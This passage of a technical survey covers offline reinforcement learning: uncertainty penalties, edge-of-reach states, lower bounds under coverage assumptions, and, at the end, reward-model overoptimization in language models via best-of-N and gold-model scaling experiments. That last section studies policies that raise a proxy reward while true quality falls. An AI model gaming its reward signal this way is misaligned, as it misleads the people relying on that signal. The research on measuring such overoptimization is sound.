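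With narrow logs, such as those containing only expert behavior, MSG sometimes needed a second safeguard that directly lowers the values of the learned policy's actions relative to logged ones. Ghasemipour and colleagues explain that an ensemble cannot accurately predict the values of poor actions if the data contain none. These logs have the worst coverage, so the ensemble is least informative when the learner most needs its uncertainty penalty.

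### Features that hide what is new

A penalty based on features treats two cases as identical if their features are the same. Suppose the clinic's log contains 10,000 records of a high dose at a reading of 160, all for patients under 60. The new policy also gives this dose to older patients at that reading, but the learner's only features are the reading and the dose. The new cases therefore match 10,000 records, and the penalty is tiny. If age were a feature, they would match none. Held-out records cannot reveal the omission, because no older patient in the log received the dose.

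Neural networks learn their features from the data, which makes such omissions harder to notice. Jiang and Xie describe a common shortcut that uses the last layer of a trained network as φ in the linear penalty formula. This breaks the theoretical guarantee. The last layer is trained to fit the logged cases, so it may leave out a variable that hardly varied in those cases.

Khan and Šiljak found a similar omission when they changed the environment rather than the policy. All their training data had the same friction. On a slippery floor, one-step error rose to 2.79 times its normal level, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times. A change in lighting, which did not affect the block's movement, raised disagreement by 13 percent. The networks received three consecutive images, but removing all motion from the images changed one-step error by at most a few percent. They conclude that more varied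 networks would not help if none of them used the block's past movement.

### How well do penalties track errors under a new policy?

*Model-based* learners, such as the DreamerV3 agents in the tandem replication, train the policy in simulated episodes (rollouts). MOPO (2020) subtracts a penalty from the reward at each simulated step. In theory, the penalty should be at least as large as the effect of the model's error on the expected later return. That effect depends on the true transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know, so in practice MOPO uses the largest amount of noise that any network in an ensemble predicts for the next state.

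In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested how closely this and other penalties follow the model's actual error, using logs from two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. In the first test, they trained models on one log and evaluated them on logs that other policies had produced. In the second, they trained policies inside the model without a penalty and selected the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then replayed each state and action from the model rollouts in the real simulator to get the true next state.

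The table shows the rank correlations between penalty and error. A value of 1 would mean that the penalty ranks all cases in order of their error.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other policies' logs | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, other policies' logs | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two networks | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
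| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence of one network from the others | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The first three penalties remained informative under model exploitation, though clearly less so for HalfCheetah. Lu and colleagues conclude that detecting the errors that arise in offline model-based learning needs further work. The ensemble standard deviation was also better at identifying large model errors than cases far from the logged data. It ranked a case from the 10 percent with the largest errors above another case about 90 percent of the time. For the 10 percent of cases farthest from the logged data, the figure was 79 percent. Some distant cases therefore had small penalties. This does no harm if the model is accurate there, and Lu and colleagues suggest that such cases may even help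 the policy generalize.

A high correlation doesn't make a penalty valid. Dividing every penalty by ten would leave the correlations unchanged but could make every lower bound too high. The policies in the second test had also exploited the model with no penalty applied. Training with a penalty would push a policy toward cases where the penalty is too small relative to the overestimate, and a test on other policies may contain few such cases.

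More recent tests suggest that model disagreement can become worse at ranking errors away from the training data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) measured the rank correlation between disagreement and error for five networks that predict image features. It was 0.678 for states and actions like those of the task policy and 0.027 for random actions, with an uncertainty interval for the latter that included zero. The environment was the same in both cases, so the comparison is close to policy-induced shift, although the errors were in learned features instead of physical positions.

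Disagreement between predictions can also become a less reliable indicator of error over long rollouts. *Biased Dreams* (2026) studies recurrent world models that make predictions in a learned, compressed description of the state. Over long rollouts, disagreement about the next step stopped reflecting accumulated error, and the models overestimated rewards. In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, disagreement kept growing with rollout length, but its rank correlation with physical error at a given step fell from 0.56 after one step to 0.22 by the fifteenth, even with actions like those in the training data.

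### Exact dynamics, untrained values

A penalty on the model's next step can be perfectly accurate and still fail to protect against errors in later values. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu et al., 2024) shows this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics. The model then had no errors, so every penalty for model uncertainty was zero. The table gives scores on D4RL, a standard benchmark of logged data, where 100 corresponds to expert performance. MOBILE was the strongest penalty-based method in the comparison, and RAVL is the paper's proposed alternative.

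| Robot and log | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium and expert data | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Hopper, mixed data | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Walker2d, medium data | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert data | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium data | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |

The cause is the short rollouts that these methods use to keep model errors from accumulating. Each rollout starts from a logged state and stops after a fixed number of steps. Some states can be reached only at the last step under any policy. Sims and colleagues call them *edge-of-reach* states. The learner uses their values as targets for the previous step but never simulates an action from these states, so it never corrects those values.

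In the corridor, suppose the log contains the first two states but not the third, and each simulated rollout lasts one step. A rollout from the second state can reach the third but stops there. If the network assigns the third state a value of 5, the target for going forward from the second state is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, although the correct value is 1. The model predicts the reward and the next state exactly, so a penalty for model uncertainty subtracts nothing.

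The value function is trained on the simulated rollouts as if they were logged data. The policy's full episodes continue past the end of these rollouts and reach state-action pairs that the training data do not contain. Errors in the values of those pairs then spread to earlier steps, as in Q-learning.

Sims and colleagues confirmed this explanation in a simple environment where an agent moves around a plane. With exact dynamics and ten-step rollouts, the estimated values grew without limit and the policy ignored the reward. Correcting only the values of edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 percent of the states sampled in training, solved the problem completely. On the benchmark, estimated values also exploded with a learned model. Errors in predicted rewards could not explain this, because the rewards would have had to be around 10⁸, and those in the simulated data stayed below 10.

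The penalties worked with learned models because penalizing model error also discouraged the policy from seeking out edge-of-reach states. Sims and colleagues found that the penalties tended to be larger where an ensemble of value functions disagreed more, and both model and value uncertainty tend to grow with distance from the log. RAVL addresses edge-of-reach states directly by using the lowest estimate from an ensemble of Q-functions as the target. All the Q-functions share this target, a practice Ghasemipour and colleagues warn about, though they also found that shared minimums worked well in small ensembles on locomotion tasks like those in the table.

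The benchmark's learned models are very accurate, which may make edge-of-reach states look more important than they are elsewhere. Sims and colleagues note that a task with larger model errors may require penalties for both model error and edge-of-reach states.

### What well-built penalties achieve

An imperfect penalty can still improve a policy considerably. Lu and colleagues tuned the type and weight of the penalty, the number of networks and the rollout length for each of 12 benchmark logs. The average score rose from 34.2 for MOPO to 65.2, with statistically significant gains on nine logs. On nine logs, the tuning selected one of the two ensemble penalties that had generally tracked model error best. The tuning relied on scores from the simulator, which an offline learner would not have. With a single setting and an automatically adjusted weight, the average was 49.0, which is 43 percent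 above MOPO.

The right penalty weight can vary greatly between logs. In Upadhyay's experiments on a log of varied Hopper data, the method scored 13.7 with a weight of 1 and 58.1 with no penalty. Using a separate weight for each of four tasks raised the average score only slightly, from 57.7 without a penalty to 59.4. These comparisons used one run per task. The underlying method already avoids estimating the values of actions outside the log, which may explain why the penalty added so little.

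Ensemble penalties have also been useful outside simulation. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses one to train policies for real robots from logged data. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined whether ensemble disagreement in this kind of model is informative or merely higher in difficult episodes. Differences between episodes accounted for roughly half of the relationship between disagreement and error, but disagreement still tracked error with the episode and the number of predicted steps held constant.

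Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, use disagreement to decide when to stop a simulated rollout rather than as a penalty. Their method, NEUBAY, typically simulates 64 to 512 steps, while MOPO used at most five. Long rollouts reduce the influence of untrained values at the end. With γ = 0.99, an error of 10 in the final value changes the starting estimate by 9.5 after five steps but by only 0.06 after 512. This may help explain why Lu and colleagues' tuning sometimes selected rollouts of more than 40 steps.

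NEUBAY, which trains a policy that can adapt to what it observes after deployment, was competitive with leading pessimistic methods across 33 datasets and set the best known results on seven. In a two-option example, the log contained only one option, which succeeded half the time. A large enough uncertainty penalty made the pessimistic learner choose that option forever, while the adaptive policy briefly tried the other and then kept whichever worked better. The adaptive policy did slightly worse than the pessimistic learner when the other option was bad and much better when it was good.

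## When is good coverage still not enough to learn?

The basic error bound requires three assumptions: a finite concentrability coefficient, realizability and Bellman completeness. Supervised learning needs only counterparts of the first two. If the training data cover the test cases and the function class contains the true function, enough data will give accurate predictions. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that the first two assumptions are not enough for offline reinforcement learning, but they did not prove it.

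A proof that good coverage is not enough must apply to every possible method. The usual approach is to construct several environments that produce almost the same log but have different correct answers. If n records are too few to tell the environments apart, no method can be right in all of them.

### Errors that grow at every step

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, studied problems with H steps in which the Q-function of every policy is linear in d known features. Their data vary equally in every feature direction, which is the best feature coverage possible. Ordinary regression on such data would be accurate everywhere if there were only one step, but with H steps, estimating a policy's return to within a constant error can take on the order of (d/2)^H records.

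Their construction has eight features and ten steps. Each step has four ordinary states and one special state, and the log contains only ordinary states. From an ordinary state, the first action leads to the special state of the next step, and the second leads to an ordinary state. The special state's feature vector is half the sum of four ordinary ones, so linearity makes its value twice that of taking the first action in an ordinary state. That action gives no reward, so its value equals that of the next special state. Values therefore double with each step back from the end.

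In the last step, the reward in ordinary states is 1 or −1, with an average of either 0 or 1/1,024. Episodes start in a special state, so ten doublings make every policy's return either 0 or 1. To find out which, the learner must distinguish the two averages, which takes about a million (1,024²) records. With 20 steps, it takes about a trillion.

The maximum density ratio is infinite here because the special states never appear in the log, but the relative condition number is at most 8. A small condition number was enough for the clinic with a single decision, but learning over many steps also requires a further condition such as completeness. Completeness fails in this example because the Bellman operator returns a linear function only if the special state's value is already correct.

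Wang, Foster and Kakade also prove that ordinary least squares works without completeness if the shift is small enough. Suppose that, in every direction, the features one step ahead vary at most C_h times as much as those in the log. The bound on the squared error then contains the product of the C_h over all steps. If each C_h is 1.1, the product over 100 steps is about 14,000.

### A test with pre-trained features

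Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, tested whether errors grow like this with features from trained neural networks. For each of six simulated control tasks, they trained an agent online and then tried to evaluate its final policy from a log. The features came from the last hidden layer of the agent's own value network, so the network's output was already an estimate of the policy's values that was linear in those features. They also chose the regularization strength that gave the smallest true error, which an offline analyst could not do.

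Each log contained a million records from the evaluated policy. The researchers then added records from random behavior. The table shows the typical error of LSTD, which estimates values by solving a system of linear equations. The true values averaged about 321 for Hopper and 337 for Walker2d.

| Log | Error, Hopper | Error, Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated policy only | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| With 0.5 million random records | 9.4 | 32.7 |
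| With 1 million random records | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| With 2 million random records | 16.9 | 67.8 |

Extra data made the estimates worse, even though the density ratio stayed low. Even in the last row, a third of the log comes from the evaluated policy, so the ratio is at most about 3. Another test added a million records from one of four weaker policies and used fitted-Q evaluation to make the estimates. In 19 of 24 combinations of task and weaker policy, the error was larger than the difference in value between the evaluated policy and the weaker one. In nine of them, the error exceeded 1,000.

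These results fit the theory's account of how errors grow. For realizable linear features, Wang and colleagues prove that the error of fitted-Q evaluation stays bounded if the features one step ahead vary less than 1/γ² times as much as those in the logged data. At γ = 0.99, they can vary only about 2 percent more. In some tasks, the measured error grew exponentially over successive rounds of fitting.

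The theorem proves that evaluation is impossible in its own examples, but the experiment doesn't show that it was impossible from these logs. Wang and colleagues point out that importance sampling with the correct weights would have worked, because so much of the log came from the evaluated policy. They also ran a noise-free simulation with 100 features that represented the true values exactly, and the error of fitted-Q evaluation again grew exponentially. Solving the same equations directly would have given the exact answer. On the control tasks, a density ratio of 3 and millions of records should have been more than enough if realizability and completeness held, so the learned features probably violate at least one of them.

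### A region that no fixed log contains

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) removes sampling noise by giving the learner the exact reward and transition probabilities for every state-action pair in the log. A helper who knows the set of environments the learner might face chooses those pairs in advance. Some problems still require a number of pairs that grows exponentially with the number of features, even though the optimal Q-function is linear in those features.

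In one construction, the agent can take a safe action worth 0.5 or choose a point a with nonnegative coordinates in the d-dimensional unit ball. The environment has a hidden unit vector w. After the agent chooses a, the episode continues with probability min(a·w/γ, 1), and the agent chooses another point. The reward for a is max(a·w − γ, 0) in one version of the environment and always zero in the other. Choosing w every time therefore gives a discounted return of (1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 1 in the first version and 0 in the second.

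The two versions differ only in a small region around w. At γ = 0.99, this region extends about 8 degrees in each direction. In 20 dimensions, Zanette's formula requires more than 70 billion points for a fixed list to include one in the region for every possible w. An online learner needs 21 tries. The transition probabilities at the first 20 points reveal w, and the last try tests the reward at w. An offline learner can also work out w from its log, but it can't then try w to test the reward.

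Neither result settled Chen and Jiang's conjecture, which concerned density ratios. Wang, Foster and Kakade's dataset leaves out the special states, and in Zanette's problems no data distribution has a small coefficient for every policy. The main examples in both papers also tend to have deterministic transitions, and the conjecture is false in that case. When each state-action pair has only one possible next state, each record gives the exact Bellman target, so the learner can measure Bellman errors without the second function that makes completeness necessary.

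### Data about unreachable states

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021). In their problem, the concentrability coefficient is at most 16 for every policy, and the class has only two functions, one of which is the Q-function of every policy. A learner still needs on the order of S^(1/3) records, where S is the number of states and can be arbitrarily large.

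There is one real decision, at the start. A safe action leads to a state that pays 3γ/8 at every later step. The risky action leads to a random member of a hidden set of intermediate states, from which the agent moves either to state X, which pays 1 at every step, or to state Y, which pays nothing. No policy can reach the other intermediate states, but the log contains them anyway. They lead to Y or to a state Z, whose reward the log never shows. The learner has to distinguish two types of environment:

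| | First type | Second type |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability of X from a reachable state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability of Z from an unreachable state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of logged moves that lead to X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of logged moves that lead to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Better action at the start | Safe | Risky |

The overall frequencies in the log are the same in both types. Records of the risky action identify some reachable states, but if there are enough states, the log is unlikely to show what happens after any of those identified. The function class does not help separate reachable states from unreachable ones either, because the reward at Z makes all intermediate states equally valuable.

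Bellman completeness would rule out such a small class. Applying the Bellman operator to the wrong function gives different values to reachable and unreachable states, so the class would need a function for every possible hidden set. With 40 intermediate states, half of them reachable, there are about 138 billion such sets.

Foster and colleagues call the problem *over-coverage*. Removing the unreachable states from the log would make the problem easy, since the learner could measure the frequency of X directly. An online learner could try the risky action a few times. In a second construction, the data are collected by running policies, so the log contains no unreachable states. Several layers of hidden sets replace Z, and policies reach the informative reward with a probability that shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. The required number of records is then either polynomial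 in the number of states or exponential in the coefficient or in 1/(1 − γ).

*Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* shows that realizability is enough for learning under a stronger coverage condition. The condition requires Munos's original one-step coefficient to be small, and this coefficient also counts transitions from states that no policy reaches. State Z violates the condition.

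### Complete trajectories

These constructions use separate records of single steps. Logs usually contain whole episodes, which also show what happened two or more steps after an action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) shows that this extra information is not enough for policy evaluation. In the paper's example, one behavior policy produces complete episodes of H steps, the function class contains two functions, and the evaluated policy's concentrability coefficient is of order H³. A sufficiently accurate estimate still requires a number of episodes exponential in H.

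If every function in the function class gives two states the same values and neither state appears twice in the log, the learner can do no better than to pool them. The pooled group's transitions are the average of its members' transitions, weighted by each member's frequency in the log. A policy can behave very differently in this pooled environment than in the real one.

Jia and colleagues give an example with two states in the same group. The evaluated policy moves from the first state to the second and then leaves the group for good, so it is out within two steps. But the first state is much more common in the log, so in the pooled environment the policy seems to stay in the group at almost every step. With 40 steps, the policy there has at least a 2.5 percent chance of still being in the group at the end, while the group's share of the log at that step is below one in a trillion. The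 relevant coefficient is the one for the pooled environment, and it grows exponentially with H.

In this example, a learner could work out the answer from complete episodes, so the proof adds copies of each step. In each copy, one action keeps the current state and the other replaces it with a random state from the log's distribution at that step. The behavior policy chooses between them with equal probability. After ten copies, it has replaced the state at least once in 99.9 percent of episodes, and the later part of those episodes carries no information about the earlier part. The evaluated policy always keeps the state, so its return is unchanged and its coefficient at most doubles.

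### Knowing the values without knowing what to do

All of these results depend on a lack of completeness. Xie and colleagues' pessimistic method assumes completeness for the comparator and succeeds with single-policy coverage, but it also requires the class to contain the Q-function of every candidate policy. Q-learning methods usually model only the optimal Q-function, Q⋆. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) show in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that completeness and single-policy coverage are not enough when the class contains Q⋆ but not the other Q-functions.

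The agent first chooses between actions u and v. One of them pays 1 with probability 1/2, and the other with probability 1/2 + Δ, where Δ may be tiny. The better action leads to a random state in a group W_B, and the worse one to a random state in a group W_A. Each intermediate state has a single action, which pays nothing and leads from W_A to a state s_A or from W_B to a state s_B. The agent then makes one last choice, with these rewards:

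| Final state | Action x | Action y | Action z |
|---|---|---|---|
| s_A, if x is good | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| s_A, if y is good | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| s_B, if x is good | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| s_B, if y is good | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The behavior policy chooses u and v equally often and always ends with z. The optimal policy takes the better first action and then z, so its coefficient is at most 2. A class of four functions, one for each combination of better first action and good final action, is complete and contains Q⋆. All four functions give every intermediate state a value of 1, because the best final action has reward 1 in both s_A and s_B.

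The learner can't collect that reward in s_A because the log has no records of x or y. Guessing between them yields −0.5 on average, so the learner's best choice is z, which yields 0. A wrong first action therefore reduces the return by 1 + Δ, even though the Q⋆ values of u and v differ by only Δ. In a one-step problem, confusing two actions whose values differ by Δ reduces the return by only Δ.

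The learner can find the better first action in two ways. It can compare the rewards of u and v, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² records. Or it can try to learn which group each action leads to. Some records show u or v leading to an intermediate state, and others show an intermediate state leading to s_A or s_B. Combining the two kinds of record helps only if they share an intermediate state, and the log is unlikely to repeat a state until it has about √S records. With a trillion states and Δ = 0.001, both ways take on the order of a million records.

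To get a bound for any small loss ε, Liu and colleagues add a start state from which the agent enters this problem with probability 4ε and otherwise has nothing to decide. Most records are then useless. The number needed is at least of order

(1/ε) min{√S, 1/Δ²}

Complete episodes would show directly whether u or v leads to s_B, so the construction repeats the intermediate step and, as in Jia and colleagues' proof, adds an action that sends the agent to a state drawn at random from the two groups. The coefficient rises to at most 4. The lower bound becomes the smallest of 2^H, √S and 1/Δ², divided by ε and a polynomial in H.

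This does not contradict the guarantee of Xie and colleagues. A policy that always ends with z earns 1 from W_B and 0 from W_A, so its Q-function differs between the groups. A class containing this Q-function for every possible grouping would be so large that the logarithm of its size, which appears in the guarantee, would be proportional to the number of states.

### Estimation error and decision complexity

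Liu and colleagues split the learner's loss into two parts. Let F_conf be the set of functions that remain plausible after the learner has seen the log, and suppose it contains Q⋆. For an environment M with optimal policy π_M, let D(f, M) be the square of f's average Bellman error in M under π_M. If M⋆ is the true environment, their method guarantees, for any chosen λ > 0,

loss ≤ K(λ) + λ max_{f∈F_conf} D(f, M⋆)

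The second term is the *estimation error*, multiplied by λ. The first is the *decision complexity*:

K(λ) = min_ρ max_M {J_M(π_M) − E_{π∼ρ}[J_M(π)] − λ max_{f∈F_conf} D(f, M)}

Here ρ is a random choice of policy, J_M is the return in M, and M ranges over all environments whose optimal Q-function is in F_conf. The learner looks for a ρ that does not lose much in any of these environments. An environment counts for less if some plausible function fits it badly along the environment's optimal path. Similar quantities for online learning measure the fit along the learner's path, but an offline learner's path produces no data.

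In the example with u and v, a function that favors the wrong first action has an average Bellman error of only Δ along the optimal path. The estimation error is therefore Δ², but a learner that must guess the first action loses about 0.5 on average.

The split also shows a weakness in a common form of pessimism, which picks the plausible function with the lowest optimal value and then acts greedily. Suppose one plausible function assigns 1 to action x and 0 to y, and another assigns them 0.49 and 0.51. The second has the lower optimum, so the learner chooses y and loses 1 if the first function is correct. A learner that instead compares the worst case of each action chooses x and loses at most 0.02. The new method makes this safer choice, but searching over all environments consistent with F_conf takes a lot of computation, so the result is mainly about what can be learned from the data.

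### Conditions that make learning possible

Some positive results replace completeness with *density-ratio realizability*. The learner has a second class of functions that contains the density ratio w of the optimal policy. Weighting by this ratio converts averages over the log into averages under the policy:

E_{d^D}[w (f − r − γ f(s′))] = E_{d^π⋆}[f − Tf]

The learner can therefore reject any f whose weighted error is far from zero for some w in the second class. In the corridor, weighting by the always-forward policy's density ratio makes the mistaken model's average error a thousand times larger. Because the error is not squared, the random differences between a record's next state and the expected one average out, so the learner does not need completeness to subtract them. However, the method requires a class that contains the right ratio, and large ratios increase the sampling noise.

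Good coverage controls the estimation error, and these results add a condition that makes the decision easier. Chen and Jiang (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability*, assume a *value gap*, meaning that the best action in every state beats the second best by at least Δ. With a gap, the decision complexity in Liu and colleagues' analysis is at most H²/(2λΔ²) plus λ times the estimation error. With the best λ, the loss is of order H/Δ times the square root of the estimation error, so the number of records needed for a loss of ε grows as C/(Δ²ε²), where C is the optimal policy's coefficient. Their lower bound also contains 1/Δ², which suggests that the dependence on the gap is not an artifact of the analysis. Chen and Jiang's method had to know the gap or interact with the environment to achieve a comparable guarantee. Liu and colleagues' method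 does not, though its bound is weaker when λ is not matched to the gap.

Many problems with continuous actions have no gap, because some actions are always almost as good as the best one. Liu and colleagues show that it can suffice instead for values to fall quickly enough as the action moves away from the best one. *Offline Minimax Soft-Q-learning Under Realizability and Partial Coverage* (Uehara, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) uses a "soft margin", which is much less strict than a gap in every state.

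The other condition is regularization, which subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, combined it with density-ratio realizability to avoid assuming all-policy coverage or completeness. Regularization helps because a small error in the estimated values no longer switches the policy from one action to another. For example, suppose the reference policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the KL penalty has weight 0.1. If the actions' values differ by 0.001, the regularized policy chooses them with probabilities of 50.25 and 49.75 percent.

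For regularized problems, Uehara and colleagues needed a number of records proportional to 1/ε⁴. Liu and colleagues reduce this to 1/ε², a factor of 10,000 when ε = 0.01. But the newer bound applies to the loss in returns after subtracting the penalty, while the older one applies to the loss in the original rewards. The newer bound also weakens as the penalty weight α shrinks, with a factor of order 1/α² for a KL penalty, so it does not show that an unregularized problem is easy.

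Because the two parts of the loss are separate, Liu and colleagues can also combine a gap or regularization with Bellman completeness instead of density ratios. The regularized version gives Conservative Q-Learning, a widely used method that lowers the estimated values of actions that aren't in the log, its first guarantee beyond problems small enough for a table of values. The table below lists the main combinations. "Enough" means that the number of records needn't grow with the number of states.

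| Q-functions in the class | Coverage | Further condition | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every policy's | All policies | None | No |
| Optimal policy's | Every single transition | None | Yes |
| Optimal policy's | All policies | Completeness | Yes |
| Every policy's | One good policy | Completeness | Yes |
| Optimal policy's | One good policy | Completeness | No, except for linear classes |
| Optimal policy's | One good policy | Completeness, and a value gap or regularization | Yes |
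| Optimal policy's | One good policy | Density-ratio realizability, and a value gap or regularization | Yes |

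## Is reward-model overoptimization a coverage failure?

Language models trained on human preferences avoid most of the obstacles in these constructions. Each episode ends after one response, so there are no later values to estimate and Bellman completeness is not needed. The remaining risk is that a reward model that is accurate on average over the reference policy's responses may be wrong about the different responses the optimized model writes.

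For a given prompt, let r be the true reward, r̂ the reward model's score, and ε² the mean squared difference between them over the reference policy's responses. If π̂ is the policy with the highest average score, its loss relative to a comparator π_cp satisfies

J(π_cp) − J(π̂) ≤ E_{π_cp}[r − r̂] + E_{π̂}[r̂ − r]

Each of the two averages is at most √(Aε²), where A is the average density ratio of the policy in question. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) describe overoptimization in these terms in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They conclude that the problem comes partly from the algorithms and not only from gaps in the data, because a pessimistic learner would need only single-policy coverage.

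A small ε² does not guarantee a small loss, whatever the algorithm. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that for any method and any attainable A of at least 16, there is a true reward and a reward model with mean-squared error ε² for which the method loses at least √(Aε²)/4 to some comparator with an average density ratio of at most A. If the root-mean-square error is 0.01 and A is 1,600, the loss can be 0.1. When A is 160,000, the error must be below 0.001 to rule out a loss that large. For a fixed reference policy, a sufficiently accurate reward model is safe as long as A is finite, but the required accuracy depends on how far the policies move from the reference. Fluri and others make the general point that low training error does not guarantee low regret in the title of a 2025 paper, which Ackermann and colleagues cite on overoptimization as distribution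 shift.

### Choosing the best of N responses

Best-of-N sampling improves responses without changing the language model. The reference policy writes N responses to a prompt, and the user receives the one that the reward model scores highest. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each response when no two have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a single response scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then

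π_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

The difference F(y) − F⁻(y) is π_ref(y), the probability of y under the reference policy. So F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N equals π_ref(y) times a sum of N terms, F^(N−1) + F^(N−2)F⁻ + … + (F⁻)^(N−1). Each term is at most 1, so best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

The mean squared error of the reward model can therefore grow by a factor of at most N. This guarantee is strong for N = 4 but weak for N = 1,000. Suppose the true rewards of a model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model is exact for 99.9 percent of them. The other 0.1 percent have a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives them a score of 1, above all the rest. Its mean squared error is only 0.001.

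| N | Chance of returning a worthless response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | Nearly 0 |

The average score rises with N throughout, while the true reward peaks at N = 31. Drawing more samples makes the user less likely to miss good responses, but beyond 31 the growing chance of getting one of the rare mistakes outweighs this benefit.

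Huang, Block and colleagues prove a bound with the same trade-off. If N is large enough for the reference policy to produce something as good as the comparator's responses,

loss ≲ R_max A log(R_max/ε)/N + √(Nε²)

where A is the comparator's average density ratio. They also construct problems in which the loss really does grow in proportion to √(Nε²), up to logarithmic factors. Even the best choice of N leaves a loss of order ε^(2/3) in some problems with a small A, compared with ε for an optimal method. With ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. If the comparator's maximum ratio is small, and not just its average, a well-chosen N comes close to the optimal rate. But the user needs to know roughly where overoptimization begins, and that can differ from prompt to prompt.

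Their experiments include grade-school math problems, where the researchers can check answers without a learned standard of quality. With one widely available reward model, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased.

### The gold-model experiments

Measuring quality with human raters throughout training is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

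The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with two curves, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gains and β the later losses. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) with height α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the highest gain and the distance at which it occurs. The researchers chose these formulas because they fit well, not because a theory predicted them. They settled on the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to N = 60,000.

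Larger proxies had a smaller β, and for reinforcement learning α hardly depended on proxy size. More comparisons also raised the gold score, though with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the score substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times had no effect. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

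Random scoring errors alone cannot explain the decline. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variances, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better. Selecting for high scores then raises quality by less than it raises the score, but never makes quality worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

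The benefits of more data and larger proxies are consistent with this coverage explanation. It is still an interpretation, because KL divergence measures a policy's overall distance from the reference, not the density ratios of the responses that the proxy overrates. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach both the gains and the losses, although the two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score.

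The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, and measures quality by GPT-4's preferences. The reinforcement learning curve fit these results too, although a quadratic in d fit them about as well.

### What newer experiments have changed

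Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the number of comparisons (M). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and propose a rule in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached. For the smallest type of proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these scores. A line in log M did almost as well, at 99.0 percent, but lines in √M and M fitted much worse. For larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M. Under this rule, returns to data diminish quickly, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40 percent.

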